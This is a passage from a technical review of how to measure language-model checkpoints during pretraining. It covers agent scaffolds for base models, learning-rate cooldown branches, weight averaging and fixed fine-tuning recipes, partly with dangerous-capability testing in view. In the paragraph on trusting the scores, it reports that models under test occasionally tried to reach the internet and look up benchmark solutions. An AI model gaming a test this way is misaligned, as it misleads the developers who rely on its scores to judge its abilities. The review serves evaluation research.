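These results don't contradict the NVIDIA study, where five models scored zero, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model in both sets of end-to-end runs. Its scores were close under similar conditions. It scored 20.2% in the NVIDIA study from the task description alone, and 24% under ASAP without the borrowed steps, though the ASAP runs used a smaller sample of tasks. Whether ASAP would raise the other five models' scores above zero is an open question.

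A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3.5-9B did far better on software tasks than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is over three times as large but a generation older.

The mid-training data for newer base models probably includes more agent records. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's only success in their test came more from familiarity with agent-style text than from coding ability.

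### How much the format and the opening contribute

Qin and colleagues varied the format and the opening on a random sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, with three attempts at each, and found large differences. All figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, three opening steps | 4.33 | 14.67 |
| Markdown, three opening steps | 21.67 | 30.67 |
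| XML, three opening steps | 27.00 | 38.00 |
| Markdown and XML, three opening steps | 33.00 | 42.00 |
| Markdown and XML, one opening step | 27.67 | 32.00 |
| Markdown and XML, no opening steps | 24.00 | 28.00 |

Many standard scaffolds use JSON for commands. JSON is a strict data format, and a misplaced quotation mark or bracket can invalidate the whole record. With the same weights, tasks and borrowed steps, the Qwen model succeeded in 13 of 300 attempts using JSON and 99 of 300 using the mixed format. A tester who had tried only JSON would have reported that the model was nearly useless as an agent, underestimating its success rate by almost 29 percentage points.

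The opening steps mattered less. Without them, the Qwen model still solved 24% of the problems. Adding three steps raised its score by nine points and MiMo's by 14. With only 100 problems, the smaller differences in the table could partly be luck, but both models improved with each added step.

The choice of opening steps had even less effect. When the team replaced the borrowed steps with new ones from a different model, no score changed by more than three points, and MiMo stayed ahead.

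### How base models fail as agents

The most basic failure is to continue the log as prose instead of issuing a command. Yu and colleagues measured this while building the scaffold for their head-start test. When they ended the prompt with only a label announcing a command, one checkpoint continued in ordinary prose 47.9% of the time. In over half of those cases, it made up a command's output or a message from the user. Adding an instruction to act did not fix the problem, and most of the outputs that still failed repeated the instruction.

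Writing the first characters of the command for the model helped, because prose could no longer follow naturally. On a small sample, this raised the share of usable commands from 27% to 50% and the share of outputs that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Raising the limit on output length also helped, since 95% of outputs were cut off in the middle of a command at 512 tokens. Asking the model to plan first, which often helps chat models, lowered the share of usable commands from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more text to continue.

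Even when base models get the format right, they often fail to follow up on failed tests or submit their work. In the ASAP runs on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base ran tests in 86% of its attempts and MiMo in 77%. But after a failed test, they made a valid new edit only 32% and 28% of the time. Only 21% of the Qwen model's attempts and 27% of MiMo's ended in an explicit submission. Both figures are below the models' success rates, so the scaffold must also have graded edits the models hadn't submitted. Many attempts probably ran into the 30-step limit, and a higher limit might have improved the scores.

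The two models also had different weaknesses. On the 100-problem sample, MiMo produced no repair in 34% of attempts, often after long or repetitive searching, but 63% of the repairs it did produce were correct. The Qwen model produced no repair in 24% of attempts, but only 44% of its repairs were correct. Of its 128 failed repairs, 44 broke something that had worked before. A single score would not show these differences, which suggest different remedies.

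A checkpoint can score zero for reasons unrelated to the model. Yu and colleagues found that when their server was overloaded, missing responses looked exactly like failed attempts. One model scored zero under these conditions and 34.7% on a clean rerun. Testers should read some of the logs before drawing conclusions from a zero score.

### Nine checkpoints from one run

For anyone testing during training, the most useful part of the ASAP study is its test of nine checkpoints from a single run. The model was an internal one with 30 billion weights. Its training had five stages:

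- Stage 1 was general pretraining on passages of up to 8,000 tokens.
- Stage 2 lowered the learning rate and used a higher-quality mixture that included questions and instructions, but no agent records.
- Stage 3 added agent records and lengthened the passages to 32,000 tokens.
- Stages 4 and 5 kept the agent records and lengthened the passages to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens.

Qin and colleagues ran each checkpoint eight times on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Pass@1 was 10.15% at the end of stage 2, 22.95% two thirds of the way through stage 3, and 27.30% at the end of stage 3. It then rose slowly, to 29.95% at the end of stage 4 and 30.65% at the end of stage 5.

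The checkpoint repaired 10.15% of the real software problems with a three-step opening, even though its training mixture contained no agent records apart from any that happened to be on the web.

In the logs, the share of steps that the scaffold could parse rose from 88.81% at the end of stage 1 to 99.41% at the end of stage 2, and valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. So the model had almost fully learned the format before it was trained on any agent records. But at the end of stage 2, only 36.33% of its attempts produced a patch (a set of code changes) that could be applied.

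In stage 3 the model learned to do more of the work. By the end of the stage, it edited source files on its own in 42.86% of attempts, tested actively in 65.64%, and produced a usable patch in 63.88%. Repetitive loops became much rarer. The success rate per usable patch, calculated by dividing the overall success rate by the share of attempts that produced a usable patch, rose from 28% at the end of stage 2 to 43% at the end of stage 3. If it had stayed at 28%, the overall success rate would have risen to about 18% instead of 27%. So a little under half of the gain came from producing more usable patches, and the rest came from a higher success rate per patch.

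The study can't establish that the agent records caused the jump, because stage 3 introduced them together with the longer passages. An agent's log grows with every command, and a few printed files can take it past 8,000 tokens. To test the stage 2 checkpoint at all, the team had to extend its context window with a technique called YaRN, and the model may have handled text so much longer than anything it had trained on poorly. Part of the jump could therefore have come from getting better at keeping track of a long log. The additional training in stage 3 might also have helped by itself. Separating these causes would take at least two more branches from the end of stage 2, one with agent records and short passages and one with long passages and no agent records.

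Comparisons within a stage are cleaner because the data and passage length stay the same. Between the two-thirds mark and the end of stage 1, the ASAP score rose by 2.23 points, while the average of the team's ordinary benchmarks rose by 0.25. In stage 3 the figures were 4.35 and 0.09. In stage 2 the ordinary benchmarks rose more, by 2.31 points compared with 0.73 on ASAP, as one would expect from a mixture full of questions and answers. An agent test can evidently detect progress that ordinary benchmarks miss. However, with 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, the standard error of a difference can be as large as one point, so the 1.10-point gain in stage 4 and the 0.70-point gain between the ends of stages 4 and 5 may be noise.

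### How far to trust the scores

The most obvious objection to ASAP is that the borrowed opening shows the model the format but can also point it to the right part of the code. The ablation doesn't separate these two effects. An opening from an unrelated task would, because it would show only the format. Until someone runs that test, the scores without an opening are the safer measure of what the checkpoint can do alone. Those scores are still 24% and 28% for the two models in the ablation.

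How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who stole a checkpoint could easily get another model to write the first three steps, so a tester worried about misuse has good reason to include them. The method is less convenient when no suitable record exists, because the tester then has to make one for every task.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. When the team switched from SWE-agent to OpenHands, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 21.85% to 32.95%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 7.38% to 4.00%. The six models ranked similarly under both scaffolds, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. So ASAP is more trustworthy for comparing checkpoints under one scaffold than for measuring absolute ability. A developer who wants to know whether a checkpoint has crossed a threshold should try at least two scaffolds and take the higher score.

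The models might also have looked up the answers. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 logs and found attempts to reach the internet in 0.6% of them. The model seemed to be looking for a solution in only 0.07% of the logs, too few to affect the results. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects. Later checkpoints have been trained on more text than earlier ones, so contamination could explain some of the rise in scores during a run.

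The checkpoint study is also limited because all nine checkpoints come from one internal model, which outsiders can't use to rerun the study. A different order of training stages might produce a different curve, so other developers would need to repeat the test on their own checkpoints before expecting the same jump in stage 3.

ASAP reflects only one level of elicitation effort. The team tried four formats and openings of a few lengths. Further training raised pass@1 for every model they compared with its fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions.

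## What does lowering the learning rate on a side branch reveal?

Developers can only apply prompts and scaffolds to weights they have saved. For most of a run, those weights come from the stable phase, when the high learning rate lowers their scores. In a cooldown branch, the developer trains a copy of the checkpoint while lowering the learning rate, and the main run continues from the original.

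### Why a high learning rate hides progress

One popular explanation treats the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, as the height of a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) proposes that this landscape resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. Each training step uses a small random batch of text, so its direction is partly noise. At a high learning rate, the noise keeps pushing the weights up the valley sides even as they move downstream. When the rate falls, they settle towards the floor and the loss drops quickly.

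A one-dimensional model shows how the height depends on the rate. Let y be the distance from the valley floor, h the curvature of the sides, η the learning rate and σ² the variance of the noise. One training step changes y to

(1 − ηh)y + η × noise.

After many steps, the average of y² settles at ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), where the shrinkage and the noise balance. The loss in this direction is hy²/2, so its average is

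ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)), or about ησ²/4 when ηh is small.

The excess loss is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth eventually removes about nine tenths of the excess. Setting the rate to zero wouldn't work, because the weights would stop where they are. They need many steps to descend because each step closes only a fraction ηh of the remaining distance, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss.

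Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, looked for the valley in a language model with 160 million weights. They took two checkpoints from late in the stable phase and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. It fell steadily along the line from the start of a cooldown to its end. A small image classifier showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to language models. They also discuss a rival account, in which the loss curve follows a general bound from convex optimisation theory. Both accounts predict that a cooldown will lower the loss, but not how much the model's abilities will improve as a result.

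### The schedule and the cooldown rule

The warmup-stable-decay schedule consists of a short warmup, the stable phase and a final decay. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, compared several ways of lowering it and settled on

learning rate = peak × (1 − √f),

where f is the fraction of the cooldown completed. A quarter of the way through, the rate is half its peak, and halfway through it is 29%. A straight-line decline would still be at 75% and 50%. On a model with 210 million weights, the square-root rule consistently gave a lower loss than the straight line.

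Hägele and colleagues also varied the cooldown's length and found that the benefit of lengthening it levelled off at about 20% of all training steps. On a longer run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of only 10,000 steps (5%) nearly matched the older cosine schedule.

Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, investigated why the shape of the cooldown matters. They trained several branches from one checkpoint, changing only the order of the data, then averaged the branches' weights. They split each branch's error into a random part, which is how much worse the individual branches were than the averaged model, and a systematic part, which is how far the averaged model fell short of models given a much longer cooldown. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had more random error and less systematic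 error. The square-root rule and a straight line starting at 70% of the peak both balanced the two well.

The AdamW optimizer's settings affected the final loss about as much as the shape of the learning-rate decay did. A tester should therefore use the same recipe at every checkpoint, or gains from a better recipe could be mistaken for progress in the main run.

### What a branch costs

Suppose the tester forks the run after k tokens and wants the cooldown to make up a fraction c of the branch's total length. If the cooldown takes x tokens, then x = c(k + x), which gives

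x = ck / (1 − c).

A fork after 1 trillion tokens needs another 250 billion tokens at c = 0.2, or about 53 billion at c = 0.05. Forking at every trillion tokens of a 10-trillion-token run would take 13.75 trillion extra tokens at c = 0.2, more than the run itself, and 2.9 trillion at c = 0.05.

Late forks account for most of the added compute because the cooldown grows with k in the formula. That growth may be unnecessary, since Hägele and colleagues suggest that a smaller fraction is enough on a long run if it still contains enough steps. If 50 billion tokens were enough at every fork, ten branches would add only 5% to the run. But the longest run in their experiments was 460 billion tokens, so applying their finding to runs of many trillions is a guess. Developers still use long decays for their final models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 25-trillion-token run with a decay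 over the last 5 trillion, or 20%.

### How much the scores rise

Hägele and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and tracked its benchmark scores through the cooldown. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag turned upwards when the learning rate began to fall, but scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, did not clearly benefit. In their 460-billion-token run, linear cooldowns of 5%, 10% and 20% ended with average scores of 47.84, 47.98 and 47.92, so a tester using these benchmarks would have gained almost nothing from the longer branches. But these benchmarks are easy, and the model scored only about 32% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%.

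The handicap can be much larger on harder tasks. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on either 20 billion or 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate decay. They compared these with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. Every model received the same short SFT before the mathematics test. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

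| Model | Text-completion benchmarks | MATH Level 1, pass@16 | MATH Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The checkpoints trailed the complete runs by only about a third of a point on the text-completion benchmarks, so a tester who looked only at these would have thought the unfinished learning-rate decay hardly mattered. But the complete 40-billion-token run solved nearly twice as many of the easiest MATH problems (Level 1) as the corresponding checkpoint. The checkpoints' Level 1 scores also fell between 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, while those of the complete runs stayed steady.

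Pass@1 is less informative here because every score was below 4%. On Level 1, the 40-billion-token models solved 13 and 6 of 437 problems.

Qi and colleagues' comparison shows how large the handicap can be, but it doesn't show that a short branch would remove all of it, because they did not cool down the checkpoints themselves. The complete runs followed a different schedule from the start. Each row also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

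### Does a cooldown change which model is ahead?

If decay helped every model equally, developers could compare raw checkpoints and skip the branches. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, provide fairly good evidence for this in a narrow case. They trained models of 100 million weights with different warmup lengths, and completed 128 decay branches from five points in training. They grouped the models by peak learning rate and fork point, then ranked each group by loss before and after the decay. About 91% of pairs kept their order, and the best warmup stayed the same in 22 of 30 groups. Where it changed, the best warmup was longer after the decay.

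The evidence is less favourable when models differ in more than their warmup. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion weights and found that the improvement from decay varied with model size, the amount of data, the learning rate and the batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger improvements, which fits the valley picture because both make the steps noisier. A model trained at a high rate can therefore look worse than another model before the decay and better after it.

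Some studies assume, without testing it, that decaying the learning rate would not change their rankings. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compares ways of training bilingual models at a constant learning rate and argues that the schedule does not affect the relative conclusions because all the models share it. That is plausible, but some methods could still gain more from decay than others.

Checkpoints from the stable phase of one run share a model size and a learning rate, and usually a batch size. But they differ in how much data they have been trained on, which Ajroldi and colleagues found also affects the gain from lowering the learning rate. Raw checkpoints are probably a decent guide to whether an ability is growing, but a poorer guide to how fast. A developer could cool down two or three widely spaced checkpoints to see whether the gain is changing.

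Forking an earlier checkpoint sometimes gives better results than forking the newest one. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes further training of existing models for online shopping, with limited search data. Search scores tended to fall late in the constant-learning-rate phase, so the team got the best results by starting the learning rate decay from an earlier checkpoint. A tester who wants to measure the strongest capabilities a run has produced so far may need to fork it at more than one point.

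### Separating the learning rate from the data

Changing the data during the decay, as in *Agaram 2.5B*, makes the effect of a cooldown harder to measure. At Shopify, three search and recommendation scores rose by about 3%, 7% and 22% over the decay, but the data changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the lower learning rate. Stage 2 of the run that Qin and colleagues tested with ASAP has the same problem.

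The control is to cool down on the unchanged mixture, as Hägele and colleagues did. It also helps to train a second copy for the same number of tokens at the constant rate, because the branch receives extra training as well as a falling rate. Suppose a checkpoint solves 20% of a set of tasks, and three copies each train on another 50 billion tokens:

| Copy | Mixture | Learning rate | Score after training |
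|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unchanged | Constant | 21% |
| B | Unchanged | Cooldown | 26% |
| C | Better data | Cooldown | 34% |

In this invented example, extra training adds one point, the cooldown adds five and the better data adds eight. Training a fourth copy on the better data at a constant learning rate would show whether the data helps more when the rate is falling.

Copy B's score is the best estimate of the capabilities the main run has already produced. Copy C's score is closer to what someone who stole the checkpoint could achieve, because a thief would have no reason to keep the old data mixture. A developer who wants to follow the run over time and has enough compute for only one branch should choose B, because C's score also depends on how good the new data is.

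### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints can substitute for the side branch, and it takes much less compute because it needs no training. In the valley picture, the checkpoints lie at random points on either side of the river, so their average lies closer to the floor. If the offsets of N checkpoints are independent, averaging divides the mean squared offset, and with it the excess loss, by N. Averaging ten checkpoints would remove about nine tenths of the excess, roughly as much as a tenfold cut in the learning rate.

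Averaging also resembles a decay more directly. Suppose the weights start at w, and two stretches of training change them by u₁ and then u₂. The three checkpoints are w, w + u₁ and w + u₁ + u₂, and their average is

w + ⅔u₁ + ⅓u₂.

Averaging checkpoints reduces the effect of later updates, as a falling learning rate would. *WSM* (2025) uses this connection to convert a chosen decay schedule into weights for the average. The match is only approximate, because a real decay also changes the parameters from which each later update is computed.

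*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, reports that averaging stable-phase checkpoints raised one model's score on the HumanEval coding test from 54.3 to 61.6. The model had 100 billion weights, about 10 billion of them active for each token. To compare averaging with an actual decay, the team forked a smaller model after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained each copy on another 250 billion, one at a constant learning rate and one at a falling rate. Averages of the constant-rate checkpoints beat the decaying copy early on and roughly matched it later.

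Other results are less favourable. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging improved their 210-million-weight model considerably, but less than a real cooldown did. Differences in model size, checkpoint spacing or the number of checkpoints averaged might explain the disagreement. *Nemotron 3 Super* used averages to track the model's quality without separate decay runs. The gap between averaged and ordinary checkpoints narrowed substantially during the real decay, as expected if averaging and decay remove the same noise. The developers could choose the best of three averages at each point, which is sensible for picking a model but slightly inflates the scores, because the best of three noisy results is partly luck.

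The spacing between averaged checkpoints matters because those too close together share the same offset, while those too far apart mix in outdated weights. The ByteDance team found that about 8 billion tokens worked well for a model with 13 billion weights, and about 80 billion for the one with 100 billion. They usually averaged ten checkpoints. At the wider spacing, ten checkpoints span 720 billion tokens and are on average 360 billion tokens old, so the averaged model could easily miss an ability that has only just appeared. Early in a run, when the weights are changing quickly, wide spacing made the average worse than the latest checkpoint.

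Averaging several cooldown branches is a poor use of a tester's compute. Dremov and colleagues averaged four branches trained on separate data and compared the result with one longer run that used the same total compute and data. The longer run had a lower loss for every cooldown shape they tried.

A reasonable routine would be to average checkpoints at every test and occasionally run a real cooldown to check the averages. The developer has to plan for this, since averaging requires keeping checkpoints at the right spacing.

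### Neighbouring checkpoints that generalise differently

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reported sudden switches in how models generalise from examples, so noise around a smooth path does not explain every difference between checkpoints. In one test, the model sees a few subtraction and addition problems whose correct answers are 1, 2 and 3, and must then solve 68 − 60. It answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the arithmetic.

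On this test, the open model OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar switches in other tasks, such as telling true statements from ones that only sound true. They compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, so trouble with the output format can't explain the results. On ordinary benchmarks, accuracy changed smoothly over the same run.

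When Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive OLMo3-32B checkpoints, the swings became smaller but did not disappear. A single extra training step did not noticeably change a checkpoint's answers, even at a very high learning rate, so the behaviour is not just noise from the last few steps. They suggest that simple and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that the recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they could stabilise the model in either direction by selecting the data for further training.

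These are toy tests with a tempting wrong answer built in, so they don't show that useful skills vanish and return every 20 billion tokens. But the differences can persist through further training. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on the toy tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then did much better on GPQA, a set of hard science questions outside the fine-tuning data. It even beat the final checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training.

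They did not test cooldown branches, and there is reason to doubt that a cooldown would solve the problem. A branch from 2.17 trillion tokens with c = 0.05 would train on another 114 billion, more than five times the distance between the good and bad checkpoints. The model could switch several times during that training, and how it generalises at the end might depend on which text it was trained on as the learning rate fell. Repeating the branch with a different sample of data would test this. A precaution that takes less compute is to run the same test on several neighbouring checkpoints and treat an isolated low score with suspicion.

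### Hazardous and agentic tests

None of the studies cited here measured hazardous or agentic skill on a cooldown branch with the data held fixed. Dremov and colleagues, and Topollai and Choromanska, measured only the loss. Hägele and colleagues used general-knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, and Qi and colleagues left tool use and safety for future work. The ByteDance team's coding scores are the closest to a measure of agentic skill, but HumanEval problems require short, self-contained functions, and the gains came from averaged checkpoints.

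A cooldown could have a large effect on agent tasks. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97% would raise the chance of finishing from 36% to 54%. The EvoLM results also suggest that tasks requiring a worked solution may gain more than questions a model can answer by ranking possible completions. If so, multiple-choice hazard tests would show little change even when the branch had become noticeably better at planning or carrying out a procedure.

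A developer could test this with existing methods. A cooled branch is still a base model, so they could run ASAP on the original checkpoint, a constant-rate copy and a cooled copy, or give all three the same short instruction tuning before testing them.

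## What does the same short instruction-tuning recipe show at every checkpoint?

A base model needs a short round of instruction tuning before most benchmarks can test it properly. As with a cooldown branch, the developer tunes a copy of the checkpoint and leaves the main run alone. The developer then runs the benchmarks on the copy and deletes it.

To follow progress, the developer repeats this at later checkpoints with the same recipe: the same examples, number of passes over them (epochs), learning rate, batch size and conversation format. The test prompts and sampling settings also stay the same.

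### What a fixed recipe controls

When every checkpoint gets the same recipe, a rise in scores between two checkpoints can't come from better instruction data or longer tuning. The tuning also teaches both checkpoints how to present an answer, so format problems account for less of the difference in their scores.

The recipe may suit one checkpoint better than another. An early checkpoint may need more examples before it follows instructions reliably, and a late one may lose more of its existing abilities at the same learning rate. The measured change between checkpoints therefore combines progress in the main run with any change in how well the recipe fits. Tuning the same checkpoint twice with the examples in a different order will also give slightly different scores.

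### Progress that base scores missed

In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned 23 checkpoints from a single training run on the same instruction data. Their model, 801-30B-A3B, has 30 billion weights and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The instruction data contains 6.33 billion tokens. About 5% of it is for following instructions, and the rest is split almost equally between mathematics, science and code. The table shows average scores at the start and end of two stretches of the run.

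| Pretraining tokens | Epochs of tuning | Base score | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 2 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 7 trillion | 2 | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 1 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

The two score columns use different sets of benchmarks, so only their trends are comparable. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the base score fell slightly while the tuned score rose by 1.49 points. A developer who looked only at base scores might have concluded that the run had stalled. The learning rate and the broad data mixture stayed the same throughout, so neither explains the rise.

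Cai and colleagues did not repeat the tuning with different random seeds, and they warn against reading much into small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. But across the six checkpoints in this stretch, the tuned score rose four times out of five, which would be unlikely if the whole trend were noise.

The ranking of checkpoints also changed after tuning. The rank correlation between base and tuned scores was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the ten later ones. The base scores of those ten all lay within 1.3 points of each other, so a little noise could easily reorder them and lower the correlation. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* also found that its base-model measures did not track results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions. Some base-model tests do better. Qin and colleagues report that the order of models under ASAP stayed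 the same after all the models received the same light SFT.

The recipe at 801 varied slightly between checkpoints. The earlier checkpoints received two epochs of training and the later ones received one, because the earlier ones were worse at following instructions. Cai and colleagues sensibly ranked the two groups separately.

The 23 tuning runs together used about 228 billion tokens, or 1.9% of the tokens in the main run. The tests add to this, especially when the tuned model writes long solutions.

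### ZGCM-1 before and after mid-training

The increases were much larger in *ZGCM-1*, which describes an open model with 7.4 billion parameters. Its developers used about 4.2 trillion tokens for general pretraining and 600 billion for mid-training. They applied short SFT at the end of general pretraining, at four points during mid-training, and at the end of mid-training. All scores are percentages.

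| Benchmark | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35.83 | 74.12 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 43.29 | 73.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57 | 72.64 |
| MMLU | 44.17 | 72.63 |

The last checkpoint received three epochs of SFT instead of two, so this comparison is not matched. The extra epoch seems unlikely to double a MATH-500 score, but it could account for several points. Tuning the last checkpoint again for two epochs would show how much the third contributed. Until someone does that, the probe 77% of the way through mid-training is the latest one that is fair to compare with the end of general pretraining.

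The mid-training data also included instructions, worked reasoning and agent records, so by the end of mid-training the model had already been trained to follow instructions before the short SFT began. This matters most for IFEval, where much of the 43-point rise could come from that earlier training. It matters less for measuring what the checkpoint can do now, because the effects of that training are already in its weights.

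### Abilities that few-shot prompting did not show

An older study shows more clearly what prompting can miss. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They used a general instruction set for some experiments and 6,000 examples of one task for others, such as summarising news or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

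With four solved examples in the prompt, the base model's scores on some tasks rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning added almost nothing. On the others, including the sentence-judging task MNLI, its scores stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on these tasks, and generally more at later checkpoints. The average gain was about 6 points at step 1,000, 15 at step 18,000 and 30 at step 505,000, after which it stopped growing.

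So pretraining had been preparing the model for these tasks even though its prompted scores didn't change. Because the tuning often used examples of the tested task, it may have taught the task as well as revealing an existing ability. But every checkpoint got the same tuning, so the larger gains at later checkpoints still show that their weights were a better starting point.

Fine-tuning on classification tasks lowered the model's scores on tasks that required it to write text by an average of 61.4% compared with the untuned model. Its classification scores barely changed after fine-tuning on writing tasks. Narrow instruction data can therefore make a checkpoint look worse at something it could do before.

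Early checkpoints did much better when the test prompt matched the format of the tuning examples, while later ones did about as well with a plain-language instruction. A developer who tunes in one format and tests in another may therefore underestimate the early checkpoints and overestimate how steeply capability rose during the run.

Sun and Dredze acknowledge two limitations. They had the resources to fine-tune checkpoints from only one small model, and they trained each one for the same number of epochs, although some may have needed more.

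### Why late checkpoints can be harder to tune

More pretraining can lower the score after tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tuned six OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after tuning, the checkpoint at about 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. It performed roughly as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

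Springer and colleagues explain this by a growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. In the valley picture, moving the weights a distance d from the floor adds hd²/2 to the loss, so if the curvature h doubles during pretraining, the same movement does twice the damage. For random noise of size λ added to every weight, the expected damage is

½λ² × (the sum of the curvatures in all directions).

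This formula holds only for small changes. For the larger changes that fine-tuning can make, Springer and colleagues measured more damage than the formula predicts.

The score after tuning rises between checkpoints only if the base model improves by more than the damage from tuning grows. Suppose an early checkpoint would score 50 on a test but tuning reduces that to 48, while a late one would score 55 but the same tuning reduces that to 47. The developer sees a decline although the base model has improved. A gentler recipe that lowered the late checkpoint's score by only 3 points would leave it at 52.

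The amount of pretraining may not be the main cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied models whose pretraining learning rate stayed constant for a long period before falling. Sensitivity stayed flat during that period and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. OLMo-1B's learning rate fell throughout its run, which could explain part of the earlier result.

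Training length may still matter. In a controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues trained very small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every case. The models trained on more tokens were more sensitive, but they had also spent more steps at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the role of learning-rate decay is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

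A fixed recipe is probably safest for comparing stable-phase checkpoints with one another, as in most of the run at 801. Comparing a stable-phase checkpoint with a cooldown branch is riskier, because the lower learning rate that settles the branch's weights may also make them easier to damage.

Evidence is mixed on whether decayed or undecayed checkpoints score higher after tuning. Qi and colleagues found that models whose learning rate had fully decayed beat undecayed checkpoints on mathematics after the same single epoch of SFT. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite for billion-weight models, even after choosing the SFT learning rate separately for each. A model with no decay averaged 34.2 over seven benchmarks, against 32.3 for one whose learning rate decayed only in mid-training. About three quarters of that gap came from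 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the result is weak evidence of a general advantage. A developer with a cooldown branch should tune and test both the branch and the original checkpoint.

### A small search over learning rates

Tuning each checkpoint at several learning rates and keeping the best result doesn't always prevent the decline. Springer and colleagues tried seven rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, at each checkpoint, and OLMo-1B still declined. They did not see the decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, which suggests that larger models may decline later or not at all.

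The search by Springer and colleagues may have failed partly because they chose the learning rate that gave the best replies to instructions, and a high rate can improve replies while damaging other abilities. Rofin and colleagues found that, among models trained to the same loss on the instruction data, those tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability. They recommend the lowest rate that still tunes the model successfully. A tester who cares about scientific knowledge or coding should choose the rate using separate questions of that kind and then run the actual test once, because choosing the best of seven scores on the actual test would inflate the result.

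Searching for the best learning rate at every checkpoint multiplies the compute. For the 23 checkpoints at 801, trying seven rates would have taken about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 13.5% of the main run, and trying three would have taken 5.8%. Running the seven-rate search at only three widely spaced checkpoints, with one epoch each, would take about 1.1%. If the best rate hardly changes, the developer can use it at every checkpoint. If it falls over the run, the developer can choose intermediate rates for the checkpoints in between and report scores at both the fixed and the adjusted rates.

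Testing can take more GPU time than training. In Sun and Dredze's single-task experiments, fine-tuning took about 28 of 277 GPU hours and testing took the rest. In their general instruction tuning, training took 360 hours and testing took 10.

### What the instruction data should contain

The choice of instruction data can considerably change a checkpoint's score on a single benchmark. The developers of ZGCM-1 tuned one checkpoint on three versions of the same pool of examples, each filtered more strictly for quality. The strictest filter gave a higher score than the loosest on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (68.59% against 58.49%), but a lower score on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark (67.56% against 73.78%). The average over six benchmarks rose by only one point. An average is therefore safer for tracking a run, and applying a threshold to a single test requires tuning on more than one set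 of instruction data.

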